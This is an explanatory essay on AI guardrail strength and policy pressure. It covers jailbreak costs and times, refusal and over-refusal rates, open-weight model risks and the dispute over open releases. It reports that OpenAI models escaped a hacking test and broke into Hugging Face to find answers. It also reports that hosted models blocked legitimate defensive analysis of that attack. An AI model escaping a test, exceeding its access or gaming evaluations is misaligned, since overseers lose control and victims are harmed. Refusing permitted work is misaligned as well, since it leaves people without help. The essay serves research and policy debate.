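FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for cyberattacks alone at $24 on Grok. The announcement's figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

The two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks could still be vulnerable, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be much stronger. It also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the previous OpenAI model, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had found one that spring. According to The Decoder, that jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards and may have fixed the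 flaw before July, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

Government pressure may have strengthened the guardrails on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which both resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks in July. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted all the attacks. Unless the companies had recently tightened the filters on those models too, the older models had strong guardrails before the government stepped in.

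Other kinds of pressure don't explain the results well. Regulators in several countries had been investigating xAI since January, yet its model did worst, though those investigations were about sexual images, which FAR.AI didn't test. Google had signed the same EU code of practice as OpenAI and Anthropic, but FAR.AI still got past Gemini's guardrails for under $300.

### How long guardrails hold out against experts

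The UK AI Security Institute measures a guardrail by how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the biology guardrails of two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model with an attack that was already public, but more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, for which they had to invent a new attack. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer, but it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

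Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the team needed about five hours to break one model's guardrails against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break those against other harms. Among the newest models from different providers, he said, some took 30 minutes and others five hours.

An expert criminal could also spend seven hours on an attack, but would have to avoid being banned during that time. A tester working with the provider may not face that risk, so the figures may understate the protection that a hosted service gives.

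The tests themselves put mild pressure on companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the lab shares the flaws it finds with the companies, which try to fix them and report back. The companies cooperate voluntarily, so the pressure works best on those that already want better guardrails.

### Which harms models refuse

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) breaks down refusals by type of harm, covering many models and 14 categories. Pooled across models, the refusal rate was about 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm, but only 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.

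*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports how often a model answered harmful requests. In one set, it answered 69% of requests about fraud and other non-violent crime, 57% about cyberattacks, 52% about violence and weapons, 42% about drugs and other illegal goods, and 37% about sexual content. The cyberattack figure could be off by about 16 percentage points because it is based on only 37 requests.

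The papers used different requests and models, which probably explains why their results on violence differ so much. The order of the harms within each paper is more informative than the exact percentages.

| Harm | Main pressure on providers | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | EU duties, but no known lawsuits by victims | Over 7 hours of expert work on one leading model |
| Cyberattacks | EU duties and US export controls | 6 hours on GPT-5.5, $24 on Grok 4.5 |
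| Fraud | Very little | One model answered 69% of requests |
| Sexual content | Investigations, lawsuits and new laws, mostly about images | One model answered 37%, and models refused 92% of requests about sex crimes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Dozens of lawsuits and a California law | Models refused 91% of requests |

The last three rows fit the idea that guardrails are stronger where legal exposure is greater, but biology and specialised advice do not. Providers' guardrails are strongest on biology, although no victim has sued. Families have sued over dangerous drug advice, yet models still answer most questions in the specialised advice category.

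The value of legitimate requests explains more of the pattern. Customers want medical and legal answers, so a provider that refused to give any would lose business. But almost nobody has an innocent reason to ask how to make a pandemic virus more deadly. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with fewer benign uses. Fraud is at the other extreme, since a scam email can look just like an ordinary sales email.

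A high refusal rate for self-harm requests is also weak evidence that a model would avoid the failures described in the lawsuits, which mostly happened in conversations that went on for weeks or months.

Refusal rates can also mislead when they exclude requests that the provider's service blocked. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, one version of Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 50% of the requests about weapons of mass destruction, but the paper left out blocked requests, so this figure may exclude the most dangerous ones.

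The repeated tests of Grok remain the best evidence on images, which none of these figures covers. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also includes image generators, says that fragmented testing makes it hard to tell whether safety is keeping up with ability.

#### Planning violence

Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 by posing as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations or bombings. The chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

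ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, so ChatGPT and Character.AI were among the eight that usually helped. By then, families had been suing Character.AI for more than a year and OpenAI for several months. Those suits were mostly about self-harm, and the guardrails they encouraged don't seem to have extended to violence.

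My AI is a special case because it runs on ChatGPT, as Gizmodo points out. If Snapchat added the stricter guardrails itself, that fits Tsoy's supply-chain model, which predicts that a downstream firm will add protection when the provider's is too weak for its customers. Snapchat has many teenage users, so it has more to lose from such answers.

The test was small, with 720 responses. Each conversation began with two messages that hinted at violence before the researchers asked for help, so the chatbots had a fair chance to detect the warning signs.

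### Do newer models have better guardrails?

Comparing successive models from one company controls for some of the differences between companies. In August 2025 FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people to support terrorism, child abuse and other clearly harmful things. Even the model that did this least often did it in about a quarter of cases.

FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models six months later. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. The rate for Google's models rose from 35% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to almost 100% with Gemini 3 Pro. Less forceful instructions reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate only to 75%, although it fell to about 25% when the model reasoned for longer.

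It is unclear whether the EU's new duties or the *Raine* lawsuit, both of which date from August 2025, caused the improvement. The EU's duties also applied to Google, which had signed a code that names large-scale manipulation as one of four risks to control. Yet Google released Gemini 3 Pro after finding, in its safety report, that the model was more likely to manipulate people than earlier models. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, which may have weakened the law's effect.

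Timm and colleagues found ten expert-made universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more. xAI was evidently able to strengthen its guardrails for biology, but either chose not to do the same in the other areas or didn't succeed.

Guardrails can improve without causing more refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than older ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, so some models blocked far more harmless requests than others with little or no extra safety. Providers therefore differ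 a lot in how well they build their filters, and a company that blames safety for frequent refusals may have a poor filter. A provider that makes a given filter stricter will still block more harmless requests.

### Capability, money and culture

There is only weak evidence that smarter models are better at spotting tricks, which would improve their guardrails without any pressure. In results from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes most of the recent progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers.

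F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) scores models on resistance to attack, with higher scores being better. In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.0 and the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.4. Grok 4.3 had scored 16.3 in July, although the leading models were fairly close in ability. F5 sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about such gaps, but its ranking broadly agrees with FAR.AI's.

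A model with a good general score can still have a specific weakness. Haiku 4.5, for example, engaged with every toxin sequence in the BioFirewall test.

A company's wealth alone doesn't explain the ranking either. Google's parent company is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was much easier to break than their models. The share of its budget that a company gives to guardrails matters more, and that share depends on its leaders and staff as well as on outside pressure.

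Culture is therefore a strong rival explanation, particularly for Anthropic, whose large and small models all score well. But Anthropic also sells heavily to businesses, and banks may demand guardrails that xAI's customers don't want. Four companies are too few to separate the effects of culture, customers and law. It would be more useful to track the same companies over time. If Grok and Gemini improved soon after EU fines became possible in August 2026, while models beyond EU enforcement did not, the law would be a likely cause.

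### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can cheaply remove its guardrails. The developer can't stop them by banning their accounts, because each copy runs on someone else's computer, and releasing a repaired version doesn't help much, because an attacker can keep using the old one.

The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts how Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after the US government objected to it, then brought it back with a new filter. No government could get an open-weight model withdrawn and changed in this way.

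Some open-weight models have strong guardrails when people first download them. In August, F5 Labs gave Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra a score of 94.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 a score of 93.2, close to those of the best hosted models. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which is almost as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 46.6 in F5 Labs' July tests. Strong guardrails protect a business that builds an ordinary chatbot and leaves them in place, but they do little against a criminal, who will remove them.

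One guardrail that might survive the release of a model's weights is leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The model may then never learn the harmful skill, so there would be nothing for users to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this can work while preserving useful abilities, but it is unclear how well it works in practice.

### How capable and widely used open models are

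The institute cites 2025 estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best hosted ones. The gap was still short in 2026. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early 2026, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026).

This limits what a hosted guardrail can achieve. If Fable 5's filters stop people from using a new ability to break into hospital computer systems, a similar ability may be available without filters in less than a year. The delay can still help by giving hospitals time to find and fix the flaws that the new model could exploit. Vaccines and other biological defences usually take longer to develop.

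The most capable open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France have also released open-weight models. By August 2025, Meta had delayed its largest open model and had suggested it might keep its most advanced ones closed, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

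Nobody knows what share of AI use runs on open models, because private copies send no usage data. The partial figures suggest it is large. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's. An open-weight model was also the most used on OpenRouter in February 2026. But a modified version may have anywhere from no users to millions, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price.

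### Who could still be pressed

Pressure can still reach companies that help people find or use an open model, and sometimes its developer.

Many people can't afford the hardware for a large model, so they rent access from a hosting firm that runs it for them. The host can filter requests and ban accounts, just as a provider can. Stout argues that whoever provides access often meets Calabresi's test of being the party that can prevent misuse most cheaply. So far regulators have mostly pursued hosts that specialise in one obvious harm. Ofcom has fined a nudification site, and the EU's new ban applies to anyone who offers such a tool. Small hosts that rent out general models without filters have attracted much less attention, and they may be unable to pay a large judgment.

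Model repositories such as Hugging Face, where developers publish their models, can make a model harder to find by removing its file. In May 2025 Civitai, a repository for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws and demands from payment companies. Copies users had already downloaded still worked.

Apple and Google could remove a chatbot's app from their stores, but they kept Grok when senators asked them to drop it. Removal would also affect only the app. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores in January 2025 after the country's privacy regulator began asking questions, but the company's open models could still be downloaded.

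**Foreign developers.** The US government has threatened Moonshot over alleged copying, not over its guardrails. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in July 2026 that the company had built Kimi K3 by training it on huge numbers of replies from Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said such copying could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Stout explains that a listing wouldn't stop Americans from downloading the model, and that a ban on the file itself might fail in court because US sanctions law exempts informational materials.

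Moonshot could fully resolve these complaints without making its models any safer. Chinese law does cover open models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says it focuses more on matters such as content control than on the particular dangers of advanced AI.

Hosted providers have some influence over open models, because this kind of copying requires access to their services. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Better account checks would therefore slow the spread of the same abilities to models without filters. Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from copying Claude.

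### The Hugging Face case

If a hosted model refuses a legitimate request, the customer may switch to an open one. The best-known example began in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried using leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.

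Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. It also identifies the attackers as OpenAI's own models, which escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. A hosted provider's models therefore caused the break-in, and an open model helped to investigate it.

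Hugging Face has a stake in this story, because its business depends on open models and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. Pouladian, a technology investor who had complained about Fable 5's filters, suggested that the team might have chosen an open model for speed or to keep its data private. Hugging Face says it tried the hosted models first and describes privacy as a second benefit, which answers most of Pouladian's doubt. It doesn't say how many requests failed, or whether it had applied for the vetted access that Anthropic offers to security teams. That access might have solved the problem, but only if the company had arranged it before the attack.

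Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Others went much further, including David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

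#### Is this common?

Sacks also cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The claim came from one developer, not from a recognised test (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Pouladian looked for a drug or climate company that had changed its plans because of a refusal and found none. Claude's refusals annoyed him, but not enough to make him stop paying for it.

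More customers may switch models because of price than because of guardrails. Pouladian cites a comparison by the software company Databricks in which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 in quality but cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Claude.

The August update to Fable 5's biology filters could also help researchers measure this effect. If biology companies moved to open models in June and partly returned after the update, while other companies did neither, the filters would probably be the reason.

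There is even less evidence about which models criminals choose, since they don't report it. An attacker whom Claude refuses doesn't need an open model yet. FAR.AI estimates that finding a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs about as much as a few months of a chatbot subscription. For now, weak guardrails at one hosted provider may undermine strong ones elsewhere as much as open models do.

### The dispute over open models

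The case for restricting some open models is that they make everyone else's guardrails less useful. In a post on 27 July 2026, quoted by Pouladian, Amodei wrote that after release "safeguards can be removed" and copies can run "beyond monitoring". He said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and regards those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He wants the government to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, but to exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities.

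He worries most about biology. He argues that someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He also thinks that the people most able to cause a catastrophe have rarely wanted to, and that AI could give their skills to people who do. Özcan and colleagues support a similar policy for different reasons. They would let developers release more capable models openly only if there is credible evidence that the risks are under control.

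Supporters of openness reply that rules written for hosted services are unfair to developers who publish their models. A hosted provider can comply with an export control by closing accounts and limit its liability by monitoring customers. An open developer can do neither, so the commentary in AI Frontiers argues that the same rule may stop it from publishing. The public would then depend on a few companies for an essential technology it could not inspect. The commentary adds that guardrails on the model are only one defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA can refuse dangerous orders, whichever model a criminal used.

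The value of guardrails depends largely on how much a model helps people who couldn't otherwise do harm. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one, but the institute also found that AI helped novices succeed at difficult laboratory work. The AI Frontiers commentary argued in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, which is hard to maintain for biology given these findings.

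The case for openness is stronger in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same abilities as attackers to find and repair flaws, often within days. The Hugging Face investigation shows that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and nobody has measured well enough which side benefits more.

The two sides agree more on testing than their public arguments suggest. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept a rule that developers get an outside evaluation before release and record why they decided to publish. Amodei would also let the results block a release. Testing before release is one of the few requirements that an open-weight developer can meet as fully as a hosted one, because the developer still has the only copy of the model at that point.
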